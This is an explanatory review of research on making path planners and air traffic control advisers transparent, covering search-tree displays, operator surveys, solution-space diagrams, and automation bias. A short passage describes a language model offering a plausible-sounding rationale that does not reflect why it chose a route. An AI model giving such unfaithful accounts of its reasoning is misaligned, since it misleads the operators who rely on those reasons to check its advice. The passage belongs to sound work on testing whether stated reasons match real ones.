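Seeing an algorithm work may not be enough for people to understand it. Zou and Borst (2025), in *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*, tested this with 40 staff and students at Delft who had no deep knowledge of path planning. Half worked with Theta*, a relative of A* that searches a fixed grid but can draw straight paths across it. The other half worked with Informed RRT*, which scatters random points over the map, joins them into a tree, and keeps reconnecting the branches to shorten the path.

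Zou and Borst designed six levels of transparency, starting with Level 0, which shows only the final path. They dropped Level 0 from the experiment because some people in the trial runs could not finish in time. At each remaining level, participants could add and remove obstacles to see how the path changed. They answered the same eight questions about the algorithm at each one and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

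| Level | What it adds | Correct, Theta* | Correct, Informed RRT* | Confidence, Theta* | Confidence, Informed RRT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The area open to the search | 32% | 47% | 58.5 | 57.3 |
| 2 | The grid or random points | 42% | 53% | 63.2 | 62.4 |
| 3 | The points explored | 44% | 57% | 66.2 | 65.3 |
| 4 | The tree of paths explored | 49% | 61% | 70.3 | 69.5 |
| 5 | An animation of the search | 54% | 63% | 75.2 | 72.8 |

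The Theta* group improved from about two and a half correct answers out of eight to just over four. Scores were significantly higher at Levels 4 and 5 than at Level 1 for Theta*, but only at Level 5 for Informed RRT*. Part of the improvement may come from practice, because everyone saw the levels in the same order and answered the same questions five times. Zou and Borst kept this order because each level includes the information from those below it, so participants who started at the highest level would already have seen what the lower ones contained.

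More detail sometimes confused people, mainly when the algorithm did something they did not expect. At Level 2, participants saw the grid that Theta* uses, but the path did not follow the grid's lines. Some found this more puzzling than seeing no grid. At Level 5, Theta* moved its search to the point with the lowest f each time, but the animation did not make this rule clear. The search seemed to jump around, so some participants concluded that the algorithm was random. The display also coloured whole grid cells, although Theta* examines only a single point in each. This led some people to change correct answers to wrong ones at Levels 4 and 5.

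Participants did significantly better with the random algorithm than with Theta*, although Zou and Borst had expected the random one to be harder to understand. They suggest that people could easily see the random points and grasp the strategy behind them. Theta* is more orderly and always returns the same path for the same map, but its strategy was harder to see.

At higher levels, participants became more confident in both right and wrong answers, though they were generally more confident in the right ones. An operator who has watched an animation may therefore feel sure of a mistaken idea of how the adviser works. Zou and Borst propose clearer displays, or feedback that corrects the user's misunderstandings. They asked participants how the algorithms work, so the scores do not measure whether anyone would have rejected a bad route.

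Collecting the information also takes computing time. Extracting every search tree during a search can slow a planner significantly, but recording only the data needed to rebuild the trees later slowed it by less than 20%. A designer can therefore record this data for every recommendation and draw the tree only when an operator asks for it.

### What operators want to see, and when

In a survey accompanying the taxonomy, Zou and Borst asked twelve licensed air traffic controllers and twelve drone experts which information they would want when supervising automatic drone routing near an airport. Participants rated twenty items, such as the search tree or the predicted smallest distance between two aircraft, for a simple conflict, dense traffic, and a case in which the planner fails to find a route.

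Both groups rated operational information as significantly more useful than engineering information, with effect sizes of about 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. One controller wanted the reasons for a route and its disadvantages, but commented, "I don't think how it finds this route is useful." Over a quarter of the controllers would never display the algorithm's inner workings.

Controllers rated information about the planner's inner workings significantly higher when the planner failed than when traffic was dense. Ratings were also higher for a failure than for a simple conflict, but the statistical comparisons did not confirm that difference. Zou and Borst explain the pattern by violated expectations. Operators have little reason to ask how the planner found a sensible route, but when it finds none, they want to know what went wrong.

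Suppose a 400-metre gap separates two no-fly areas, and the planner's grid points are 500 metres apart. If no point falls inside the gap, the planner may report that there is no route even though the drone could fly through. A map of the constraints would show the gap, and the search tree would show that the planner never searched it. With both, the operator can tell that the planner missed a usable route and can guide the drone through by hand.

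Zou and Borst also asked participants to sort the twenty items into groups of their own. The participants' choices formed three clusters: expected outcomes, the solution together with most of its constraints, and the internal process. Zou and Borst regard this result as support for the taxonomy, but the support is only partial, because the operators put the program's goals with its internal cost values, whereas the taxonomy counts purpose as operational. A designer who hides all the inner workings should therefore make sure the goal stays visible.

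Controllers in the European research project ARTIMATION wanted even less detail. According to Zou and Borst, the project compared three ways of presenting a program's solution to a conflict between aircraft. The "Black Box" display showed only the solution and the instructions for carrying it out. The "Heat Map" added the paths that the algorithm had explored and whether each was good or bad. "Storytelling" gave a step-by-step preview of the solution and explained the alternatives. Controllers preferred the Black Box because they were short of time. They thought the extra information would be useful in early training, and that in live work it should be hidden by default but still available.

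That preference doesn't mean the Black Box is enough for checking advice. Controllers may like it because it is quick to use, and it is quick partly because it gives them nothing to check. Similarly, participants in Zou and Borst's survey wanted less information in dense traffic, when conflicts are more likely and they might need more of it.

In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) tested several layers of information with nautical students and licensed navigators in a ship simulator. Participants in this study also favoured the layers that helped them anticipate events. But the layers did not improve every level of situation awareness, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

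### Supervising drones in moving traffic

What people ask for in a questionnaire may differ from what they use under pressure. Zou (2025), in *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, therefore had 16 people supervise simulated drones around Rotterdam The Hague Airport. The traffic moved, and the scenarios included normal operation, dense traffic and planner failures. Eight buttons let participants add or remove information:

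| Kind | Information available |
|---|---|
| Operational | Details of each turning point; closest approach on the planned route; closest approach on the direct route |
| Domain | The grid for setting no-fly areas; wind; the area the drone can reach on its battery |
| Engineering | The space the planner explored; a replay of its search |

The closest approach between a drone and a crewed aircraft turned out to be the most useful item. If both fly straight at constant speed and at the same height, it follows from their relative position r and relative velocity v:

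t = −(r · v) / |v|²,  d = |r + vt|,

where t is the time until they are closest and d is the distance between them at that moment. Suppose a drone is flying north at 20 metres a second, and an airliner 4 km to the east and 2 km to the north of it is flying west at 70 metres a second. They will be closest in about 60 seconds, at a distance of about 820 metres. This is below the 1 km limit, so Zou's display would mark the place with a red cross. If the drone hovered instead, the airliner would pass 2 km away.

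The closest approach is a good check because it does not depend on how the planner searched. A separate program can calculate it from positions and velocities, and the operator can compare it with the limit at a glance. A red cross on the direct route also explains the planner's choice of a detour, by showing that the drone needs one to avoid a conflict.

When the planner failed, participants typically looked for changes in the constraints and details of the algorithm's inner workings, which they used to understand the failure and decide how to respond. This finding agrees with the survey and is stronger evidence, because participants were dealing with a failure rather than imagining one.

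Zou also used this experiment to compare Informed RRT*, a random planner he adapted to avoid moving aircraft, with Zeta*-SIPP, which searches a grid. Participants generally reported a lower workload with Informed RRT*. Its search tree also seemed more useful after a failure, probably because the branches indicated areas likely to be free of conflict. The earlier test on non-experts also favoured the random planner. However, neither experiment establishes that random planners in general are easier to supervise, because each compared only two algorithms, with one way of drawing each.

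### Explanations fitted after the decision

A learned model has no search tree to show, so developers often explain its advice with a second calculation. One such calculation, post-hoc feature attribution, assigns each input a share of the credit for a particular output. The widely used method LIME makes small changes to the inputs, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. It adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the change each one makes.

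A hypothetical example shows what this calculation can leave out. A learned adviser gives a score for keeping an arriving aircraft in the air instead of letting it land, and recommends holding when the score is 80. Today there is a strong crosswind and the runway is wet. Consider two models that the developers might have trained:

| Conditions | Score if the model needs both hazards | Score if either hazard is enough |
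|---|---|---|
| Calm and dry | 0 | 0 |
| Crosswind and dry | 0 | 80 |
| Calm and wet | 0 | 80 |
| Crosswind and wet | 80 | 80 |

In the model that requires both hazards, crosswind adds nothing if it comes first and 80 if it comes second, so its average contribution is 40. In the other model, it adds 80 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so the average is again 40. The wet runway also gets 40 in both models. The display would give the same explanation for two models that combine the hazards differently. If the runway dries while the wind continues, only the second model would still give its advice, and the controller cannot tell from the explanation whether the advice will change.

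The shares in this example are exact, but in practice programs usually have to estimate them, which adds another source of error. Zou and Borst report the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's objection that such explanations may not accurately reflect how the original model works. Other critics prefer to call them observations, because they approximate the relation between inputs and outputs without explaining the mechanism. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends using a model that people can interpret directly, if possible.

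Attributions can still expose some faults. If the airline's name gets most of the credit for a recommended turn, the model's developers should investigate. But an operator can't conclude that a recommendation is sound just because the credited inputs look sensible. The attribution also doesn't show whether those inputs are correct, so a false wind reading would get its 40 points the way a correct one would.

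Some methods avoid fitting a second model. Developers can train a network to predict separate rewards, such as one for safety and one for delay, so that the operator can see which of them favoured the action. For route planners, Brandão and colleagues calculate the smallest change to the map that would make the operator's preferred route the best one. Similarly, in the drone example, raising the minimum distance from 1 km to 1.2 km would make the planner choose east, because the western route would no longer be allowed. This explanation comes from the planner's own goal and limits, and it shows the operator how narrowly the western route qualified.

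### Planning in the space the operator sees

Designers can also choose an algorithm whose steps are easy to display. *Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) presents a planner for air traffic control that works with the same kind of free and blocked regions as a solution space diagram. In 2024, the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre introduced a solution space display to help its controllers resolve conflicts.

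The planner starts from the aircraft's position and finds the grid points the aircraft can reach in a straight line without a conflict. It rules out points hidden behind obstacles, points that would require too sharp a turn, and points that lead into another aircraft's conflict zone. It then uses A* to choose among the remaining points, and repeats the process from the chosen point until the path reaches the sector exit. A display can draw the region formed by the remaining points at each step, so a controller can see whether a recommended turning point lies inside it.

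In tests with the Dutch Delta sector and a grid spacing of 5 nautical miles, the fastest version took 3.69 milliseconds on average to find a path. At that speed, testing a hundred variations of a recommendation would take less than half a second. Another version explores a larger space and finds good paths more often, but took about 3.8 times as long.

Zou and colleagues say they did not test whether users find the algorithm easier to interpret. The drawn region would show which turning points are free, but not why the planner chose one of them. That choice still depends on what the planner minimises, which in the basic version is delay, as with the drone planner above. An extension weighs delay against separation, so its display would also need to show that weighting.

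*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, an agent that British researchers built to follow rules that controllers recognise. An agent here is a program that proposes or issues instructions to aircraft. Mallard is meant for airspace where aircraft follow fixed, satellite-guided lanes, so it chooses among lanes, heights and speeds instead of arbitrary headings.

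Mallard first gives each aircraft the most efficient plan and simulates up to an hour of traffic. If two aircraft would come too close, Mallard picks a strategy from a list ranked by experts, such as moving both to parallel lanes. It then simulates the whole airspace again, because the change may cause a new conflict with a third aircraft. The simulations include different winds, slow pilot responses, and a 15-minute loss of radio contact. If a strategy fails, Mallard goes back and tries another.

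Each action in the plan is linked to its manoeuvre and to the condition that triggers it, such as two aircraft being more than 5 nautical miles apart laterally. A controller can therefore trace an instruction back to the conflict it was meant to solve. The display could show only the instruction at first and add this trace on request, as the ARTIMATION controllers would have preferred. To explain why Mallard did not choose another action, the trace would also have to include the strategies that failed in simulation.

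The trace records the actual decision, so it avoids the problem of post-hoc attributions, but it can't show that the simulation was wrong. The evidence so far comes from early tests in simplified scenarios and preliminary walkthroughs with British controllers, which suggested that Mallard's behaviour matched expert reasoning.

### Asking which aircraft matter

Controllers may be able to judge an agent's reasoning without seeing its algorithm. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) tried this with two agents from the research programme Project Bluebird. Hawk follows rules and decides only on the next instruction, while Falcon optimises the plans of several aircraft together. Both agents' displays highlighted the aircraft that limit what the selected aircraft can safely and efficiently do, and Falcon's also showed its plans.

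Controllers watched the agents direct simulated traffic and commented aloud. In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The difference in speed was only 12 knots, which one controller called "basically nothing". At that rate, the faster aircraft would need 25 minutes to gain 5 nautical miles. The highlighting let the controllers see, without knowing Hawk's rules, that it was being too cautious.

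Even with the highlighting, the controllers could not work out why Hawk kept giving headings to another aircraft that they thought could have gone back to its own navigation. Falcon's complete plans gave them more to judge but were harder to interpret. When Falcon selects relevant aircraft, it also looks for others that affect them, so it may turn one aircraft because of another that is far away.

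Procter and colleagues found that transparency did not guarantee trust. Controllers often thought that the agents fell short of good professional practice, and repeated mistakes made them more negative. This is a good result for a display meant to support checking, because clearer information helped people find fault with the agents. The findings are preliminary. The researchers do not report how many controllers took part, and they did not measure how many of the agents' mistakes the controllers caught.

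### Reasons written by a language model

A language model could turn any of these records into sentences. Zou and Borst point out that text can convey exact numbers and abstract ideas that are hard to draw. But a sentence can sound like a record of the decision when it is only a plausible guess.

A language model given only the airport map and the planner's recommended western route might write that the drone should pass to the west to stay clear of the landing airliner. The western route does stay clear, but the planner chose it for another reason, since the eastern route stays much further away. The explanation would reassure an operator worried about gusts, even though the planner ignored gusts.

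Given the planner's goal, limits and costs, the language model could instead write that the western route is 30 seconds faster than the eastern one but passes 1.4 km closer to the airliner. An ordinary program could check both numbers against the planner's record before the text appears. Marandi and colleagues similarly left the reasoning to a conventional program, but they did not test the answers with operators.

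If a language model produces the advice itself, there may be no separate record to check its reasons against. The rationale is more text from the same network, and operators can't tell from its wording whether the stated reason influenced the choice. Developers can test this by changing the input that the rationale names. Suppose the western route takes 450 seconds and the eastern route 480, and the model recommends the western route because of flight time. Developers can raise the western time to 520 seconds and change nothing else. The model should then recommend the eastern route. If it doesn't, flight time was at most part of the reason.

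Such tests need many cases, so developers have to run them before the system goes into service. An operator with half a minute to answer can only check the rationale's statements about the traffic, such as the airliner's position and how close the drone will pass to it.

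## Checking a recommendation in the time available

An operator with thirty seconds to answer cannot look at every conflict zone, sensor reading and search record that a display offers, and so has to know where to start. The research on ecological displays doesn't set out a full order of checks, but parts of it suggest one. Rasmussen and Goodstein would have operators begin with purposes in a serious disturbance. Means-ends links lead from a purpose down to particular measurements. Researchers at Delft also worked out the quickest way to find the aircraft that limit a recommended turn, which is to begin with the conflict zones next to it. Put together, these give five questions:

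1. Which purpose does the advice serve?
2. Which constraint makes an action necessary?
3. Does the recommended action respect the other constraints?
4. Which data decide the matter?
5. Does an independent source confirm those data?

Nobody has tested this order as a whole, but each answer should leave the controller less to check. In a sector with eleven aircraft, ten neighbours could block a turn, but usually only one or two conflict zones border the recommended point. The controller can then check the positions of only the aircraft that produce those zones. However, a very large position error could make a conflict zone that belongs on the recommended point appear far away from it, and the controller would miss it.

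An operator who starts with the recommended action may ask only whether it is safe, and so approve a turn that is safe but not needed to resolve any conflict. Asking first about the purpose and the need for action helps prevent this. When asking about other constraints, the operator can consider whatever the adviser leaves out.

The most important data to check are those in which a plausible error would change whether the recommendation is acceptable. If a turn keeps two aircraft 20 miles apart (all miles in this section are nautical), a 7.5-mile error in one aircraft's position cannot bring them within 5 miles of each other, so the controller doesn't need to look for an independent source for that position. If the turn leaves them only 5.1 miles apart, checking that position is worth most of the remaining time.

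Experienced people already divide their effort in a similar way. *Metarecognition in Time-Stressed Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Wolf, 1996) describes critical-thinking strategies that supplement recognition of familiar situations. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) turns a model of this kind into a training method, with naval decisions as the main example. A controller can recognise a familiar conflict quickly and spend the time saved checking the one reading that could make the usual solution wrong.

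### Accept, reject, replace or wait

The answers lead to one of four responses:

| What the operator finds | Response |
|---|---|
| An action is necessary, the recommended one respects the constraints, and the deciding data hold up | Accept |
| Nothing makes an action necessary | Reject |
| An action is necessary, but the recommended one breaks a constraint or rests on doubtful data | Replace |
| No action is necessary yet, and better evidence will arrive in time | Wait |

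When an operator rejects bad advice about a real conflict, the conflict remains, so the operator usually has to find another solution. That solution needs the same checks, because the operator may be relying on the same false data as the machine. Replacing valid advice with a better solution is reasonable only if there is time to check that solution too.

Waiting is awkward under management by exception because the operator must first veto the advice. A designer could add a "hold" button that pauses the countdown without rejecting the advice, provided the display also shows how long the problem can be left.

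Sometimes an independent source contradicts the adviser and the operator can't tell which is right. Pearson et al. (2016) gave people conflicting information from an automated tool and a human about the safest route for a military convoy. Participants trusted the tool less as workload rose and trusted the human more as perceived risk rose. Neither workload nor risk is evidence about which source is correct, so these shifts in trust are a poor guide. The operator would do better to look for an action that would be safe whichever source is right.

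### Thirty seconds for one turn

In a hypothetical example, three aircraft are flying at the same height, each at 400 knots. Aircraft A is heading north. Aircraft B is about 30 miles to the north-east of A, heading west, and aircraft C is following on B's track. A and B will collide in just over three minutes.

A has to leave the sector to the north-east, so the program recommends turning it 25 degrees right, behind B and in front of C. The program will send the instruction in thirty seconds unless the controller vetoes it. The radar correctly shows C 14 miles behind B. But C's broadcast position lags 7.5 miles behind the aircraft, so the program and the solution space diagram both place C 21.5 miles behind B.

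| Action for A | Closest approach to B | Closest approach to C, from the broadcast position | Closest approach to C, from the radar position |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 miles | 15.2 miles | 9.9 miles |
| Turn 25° right | 6.4 miles | 5.1 miles | 1.1 miles |
| Turn 25° left | 6.4 miles | 24.6 miles | 18.2 miles |

The recommended turn is evidently meant to keep A away from B and bring A towards its exit. A's current velocity lies inside a conflict zone. Clicking the zone highlights B, which the radar shows converging with A, so some action is necessary. The recommended velocity is in a narrow free strip between B's zone and C's, so on the diagram the turn respects the other constraints.

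That strip exists only if C is far enough behind B, which for this turn means about 21 miles now, or 19 by the end of the thirty seconds. The controller can therefore check just the positions of B and C and ignore the rest of the sector.

The radar shows only 14 miles between them. The controller could also notice that C's conflict zone points behind C, but the two directions differ by less than 5 degrees as seen from A. The distance between two radar symbols is easier to judge, and a display could show it next to the distance the turn requires.

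The controller should turn A left instead of following the advice. The left turn takes A away from its exit, but it keeps A more than 18 miles from C whether the radar or the broadcast is right, so the controller doesn't have to find out first which one is wrong, or why. If A could turn instantly, a left turn started up to about 42 seconds after the advice appeared would still keep A and B 5 miles apart. The controller can therefore use the full thirty seconds but cannot delay the decision much longer. Once A has turned, the controller should find the cause of the mismatch, because C's false position may also affect the next recommendation.

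### The Delft experiment

Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, gave almost exactly this problem to nine master's students, four doctoral students and three professors at Delft. All had used the solution space diagram in earlier experiments, but none had worked as a controller. The researchers split them into two groups of eight with similar experience. One group could use the explicit links by clicking conflict zones or pointing at aircraft, while the other had to match zones to aircraft by eye.

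Participants supervised a sector with eleven aircraft on average. Sometimes a window appeared with a recommendation for resolving a conflict or sending an aircraft to its exit. Participants had thirty seconds to inspect the diagram, rate their agreement from 0 to 100, and click "accept" or "reject". If they did nothing, the program carried out the recommendation. The simulation ran at three times normal speed, so those thirty seconds covered a minute and a half of flight.

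Each participant worked with simple traffic, where aircraft followed organised routes, and with complex traffic, where they crossed in many places. With each kind of traffic, participants did one run without a fault and one in which a single aircraft's broadcast position lagged 7.5 miles behind its radar position. Each of these runs contained four recommendations, three of which were wrong in the runs with a fault. Three runs without advice were mixed in to make advice and faults seem rarer. Participants knew that position errors could occur and had seen two in training, but they did not know how many aircraft would be affected.

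The researchers told participants that a computer generated the advice, but they had scripted all of it, so everyone received the same recommendations at the same moments. Wrong advice was hard to write, because the turn had to look safe on the diagram for the full thirty seconds while leading the aircraft into another one. Bijsterbosch acknowledges in a thesis on the same experiment that, as a result, some recommendations broke the rules of the air or were less than ideal. A participant could therefore have a good reason to reject one without noticing any deliberate fault.

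### Better diagnosis, but no clear gain in decisions

A diagnosis counted as correct only if the participant, thinking aloud, named the faulty aircraft and explained that its reported position lagged behind the radar.

| Measure | Difference with explicit links |
|---|---|
| Diagnosing the fault | More correct diagnoses in complex traffic (p = 0.046) |
| Accepting correct advice | No significant difference |
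| Rejecting wrong advice | More rejections, but not significantly |
| Agreement with the advice | Lower in simple traffic, with or without a fault (p = 0.032 for the interaction) |
| Response time | Longer in simple traffic with a fault (p = 0.046) |
| Diagrams opened | More in simple traffic with a fault (p = 0.035) |
| Workload | No significant difference |
| Commands given by hand | 167 instead of 182, not significant |

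In simple traffic with a fault, participants took longer and opened more diagrams when the links were explicit, the opposite of what Borst and colleagues had expected. The links seem to have encouraged participants to look at more aircraft, which may be worth a few extra seconds if it leads to better decisions.

Participants in this experiment accepted about 70% of the wrong recommendations, according to counts in the thesis. Those without the links accepted 17 of 24 in simple traffic and 21 of 24 in complex traffic, while those with the links accepted 13 of 24 and 16 of 24. This difference is in the hoped-for direction, but it could be due to chance.

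The significant results are not very reliable either. Borst and colleagues compared two groups of eight on many measures, several of them in up to four conditions. Twenty independent tests on groups that do not differ would have about a 64% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. Correcting for only two tests would lower the threshold to 0.025, and none of the four significant differences in the table would meet it.

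The accounts also differ on diagnosis. The thesis describes two rounds of seven runs and reports significantly better diagnosis with the links in both simple traffic (p = 0.027) and complex traffic (p = 0.022). The 2017 article describes a single round of seven and reports a significant difference only in complex traffic. A 2016 conference paper by Bijsterbosch and colleagues also summarises the experiment more favourably than the 2017 article does. All three agree that the links helped people diagnose faults in complex traffic, but they are not independent confirmations because they draw on the same sixteen people.

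### Why people accepted advice they had reason to doubt

Participants could steer an aircraft only after it had received a recommendation. They could then steer it freely, whether they had accepted the advice, rejected it or let the time run out. Many used this rule to take over as much of the traffic as possible. They opened the diagrams as soon as a run began, looked for problems and solutions themselves, and then clicked a button to gain control of the aircraft they wanted.

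For such a participant, "accept" did not mean that the advice was right. Accepting was also easier, because accepting a conflict resolution required at least one more command, to put the aircraft back on course, while rejecting one required at least two. Borst and colleagues think that placing the accept button above the reject button may have added a bias towards accepting.

Only six of the sixteen participants checked the advice and then decided, which was the strategy the researchers had designed the task for. One of these six still accepted every wrong recommendation. The other ten used the more complicated takeover strategy, which was especially common in the group with explicit links.

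A mistaken diagnosis could also lead someone to accept invalid advice. Some participants noticed that a conflict zone looked wrong but thought the aircraft was to one side of its track, when it was actually further ahead. An error to the side would make the zone too wide or too narrow, so they concluded that the advice was valid but poor, leaving slightly too much or too little room. They accepted it and adjusted the turn by hand. The real fault remained, and they needed further commands to deal with its effects.

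Whether someone accepted or rejected a turn is therefore weak evidence of whether they had found the fault. The thesis reports that people in both groups could tell that something was wrong, but those with the links were better at finding which aircraft was responsible. Suspicion alone may be enough to justify rejecting a turn, as in the example with aircraft C. Someone who had fully diagnosed the fault could also accept the turn and correct it a moment later.

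The mix of advice also made the results harder to interpret. All the recommendations to send an aircraft to its exit were correct, but six of the ten conflict resolutions were wrong. A participant could therefore have caught every fault by rejecting all the conflict resolutions, without working out what was wrong with any of them.

### Starting from the conflict zones

Borst and colleagues thought the fastest method was to start by clicking the conflict zones close to the recommended velocity, which narrows the search to one or a few aircraft. The operator would then point at those aircraft to match each to its zone. The researchers did not teach this method, because they wanted to see what people would do unprompted. Most participants with the links relied on pointing at aircraft, which takes longer when traffic is scattered.

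Three participants discovered the faster method, and two of them rejected most of the faulty advice. This is the best evidence for starting with the constraints around the recommended action, but it is weak. One participant without the links did about as well as those two, and all three were among the ten who were trying to take control, so they may have rejected some advice in order to control an aircraft themselves. A fairer test would teach the method to one group and compare its results with those of another group.

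The thesis reports that three of the eight participants with the links never clicked a conflict zone in the measured runs. A detail of the interface may have discouraged clicking. If a participant had one aircraft's diagram open when advice arrived for another, clicks on conflict zones applied to the first diagram until the participant selected the new aircraft. The designers chose this so that advice would not interrupt someone preparing a command. Letting clicks work on both diagrams might help.

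Participants also lost checking time because they were often still steering one aircraft when a recommendation for another appeared, and most finished what they were doing before they looked at it. No recommendation expired, but the time left for checking could be much shorter than thirty seconds. Designers should either allow for this delay when they set the time limit or start the clock when the operator opens the advice.

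### When seeing alternatives helps, and when it gets in the way

The experiment made Borst and colleagues aware of a dilemma. A display of constraints helps operators judge advice, but it also shows them every other action that would work. The more of these alternatives they see, the more likely they are to disagree with a program that proposes only one action.

Some of the results fit this concern. Participants with explicit links agreed less with the advice in simple traffic, even when there was no fault. They also gave more commands that changed only speed (39, compared with 24 in the other group) and fewer that changed heading. The links sometimes showed them another aircraft that would have been more convenient to move, but they could not control it in the simulator. Some became frustrated and steered the aircraft they did control into the conflict zones of distant traffic, then gave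 more commands to get it out.

Other results fit it less well. The group with the links gave slightly fewer commands in total and did not accept correct advice significantly less often. *Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* reports another experiment with sixteen people. One group saw the variables the automation used in its reasoning, while the other had to infer them from the display. Both could compare the automation's solution with their own. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted advice, or in workload or frustration. The experiment was too small to rule out an effect, but it gives no reason to hide information to increase acceptance.

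An operator who replaces valid advice with one that is only slightly better keeps other aircraft waiting and may introduce a mistake that the program had avoided. The risk is greater when the recommendation is part of a plan for several aircraft, because changing one turn can make the others unsafe. Before the operator replaces a turn in such a plan, the display should show which other instructions depend on it.

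Seeing alternatives is clearly useful when the advice is invalid. In the example above, a controller who saw only the recommended right turn might discover that it was unsafe and still not know what to do instead. The diagram shows the left turn as well as the reasons to reject the right one.

It can help with valid advice too, if the operator has information the program lacks. Suppose C really were 21.5 miles behind B. The right turn would be valid and would take A towards its exit, but it would pass C with only a tenth of a mile to spare. A controller who expected C to speed up might sensibly choose the left turn and accept the detour. Choosing it only out of habit would add distance for an unnecessary margin.

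Designers can reduce disagreement by making the adviser solve problems as the operator would. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* summarises experiments in which controllers accepted advice more often, agreed with it more and answered faster when it matched their own way of solving conflicts. Borst and colleagues suggest that such advice might have stopped some participants from fighting the automation, although it would be hard to produce for people who respond inconsistently to the same situation.

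Advice can match a controller's style and still be wrong. A program with the wrong position for C could recommend the unsafe right turn to a controller who likes right turns, and the error might be harder to notice because the advice is familiar. The program should therefore use personal preferences only to choose among actions that have already passed the safety checks.

Borst and colleagues also thought, in hindsight, that they had given participants too much control to study fault diagnosis cleanly. Less control would make the experiment easier to interpret, but operators who are responsible for safety need to be able to replace bad advice. A better design would let operators control the aircraft whether or not they accept the advice, so that they don't have to accept a turn to change it. The advice window could offer a third button, "adjust", which opens the recommended turn for editing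 and cancels its automatic execution.

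## Keeping operators from accepting or rejecting advice unchecked

In the Delft experiment, many people accepted a wrong turn because accepting it gave them control of the aircraft. In other experiments, people accepted bad advice because they did not look closely enough at the evidence. This tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it against available evidence is called automation bias. It can lead to a commission error, in which the operator carries out a wrong recommendation, or an omission error, in which the operator overlooks a problem because the machine has not reported it.

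Operators can also reject sound advice without checking it, which researchers often call under-reliance. An air traffic controller who has dismissed three false alerts in a morning may dismiss a fourth alert out of habit, even though this time two aircraft are converging.

An operator with either habit can still have a good record. Someone who accepts every recommendation from a program that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, without knowing which 5% are wrong.

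Experience gives operators only limited protection. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found automation bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. Outside supervisory control, wrong recommendations from a program made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

### What a check costs the operator

Skipping a check can seem reasonable to the person who has to do it. Suppose a program is wrong once in a hundred recommendations, and following a wrong one costs the operator ten minutes of repair work. A check takes 20 seconds and exposes 80% of the wrong recommendations. On average, each check saves 0.01 × 0.8 × 600, or 4.8 seconds, which is much less than it costs. In general, a check pays for itself if

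p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that the check exposes the fault, L is the loss from following wrong advice, and c is the cost of checking. If a mistake could kill someone, L is enormous and the operator should check every time. But almost every check on an ordinary day will still feel like wasted effort.

Designers have the most influence over c and d. In this example, a display that cut the check to four seconds would make checking worthwhile even for an operator who counted only working time. This is a practical reason to put the deciding evidence one click away from the recommendation.

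The formula leaves out the harm a check can do when it casts doubt on good advice. Suppose the same check wrongly raises doubts about 5% of sound recommendations. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 10 are wrong and the check exposes 8 of them, but it also casts doubt on about 50 of the 990 sound ones. Only about one doubt in seven is justified. An operator who rejects advice whenever the check raises a doubt will reject mostly good advice, and would do better to consult another independent source if there is time.

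A long run of good advice makes checking seem even less necessary, but a program that is wrong 1% of the time still has a 37% chance of making a hundred recommendations without a mistake. The run is also little evidence of how the program will handle situations it has not yet faced. In one experiment with a simulated process, participants completed several trials with a flawless aid, which then disappeared for one group and gave wrong advice to another. Accuracy fell much more in the group that got wrong advice.

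*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also reports that people monitor automation too little when manual tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this. Advice can reduce workload, which is one reason to introduce it. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) studied 47 people who dealt with faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with AI-based recommendations and some without. They report that the recommendations lowered perceived workload, but this result is hard to interpret because an operator who stops checking the advice will also feel less busy.

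False alarms take up time that operators need for checking. In one experiment, 39 maritime students had to diagnose disturbances that could be false alarms. The false alarms slowed their problem-solving and changed how often they looked at each system. The students also tended to handle disturbances one at a time, which helps explain why they coped poorly when one fault led to another.

### Counting the checks

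It is hard to tell from an operator's final decision how much checking came before it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) therefore recorded which readings people looked at. Twenty-four engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something failed, an automated aid was supposed to raise an alarm, name the fault and recommend a repair. The students could check its diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and other readings, each of which took a click to open and disappeared after ten seconds. They also had to log a value every minute and react quickly to a symbol that appeared at random, so every check took attention away from these tasks.

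The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. Half of them also saw it miss two out of ten faults during training. The other half trained with an aid that made no mistakes. Both groups then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the last.

| Measure | Warned only | Warned and met missed faults |
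|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. By the second missed fault, the gap had nearly disappeared, probably because the students who had only received a warning had by then experienced a failure themselves.

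The missed faults in training had no such effect on how the students treated the aid's diagnoses. On average, students in both groups opened about 60% of the readings that the researchers had identified as necessary to verify each diagnosis. When the aid gave its false diagnosis, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups.

The students who caught the false diagnosis had already been checking more. During the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, they opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who later ordered the wrong repair. This suggests that the habits people form while the advice is good affect whether they catch bad advice later. It doesn't prove it, because students who understood the system better may have been more likely both to check and to catch the error.

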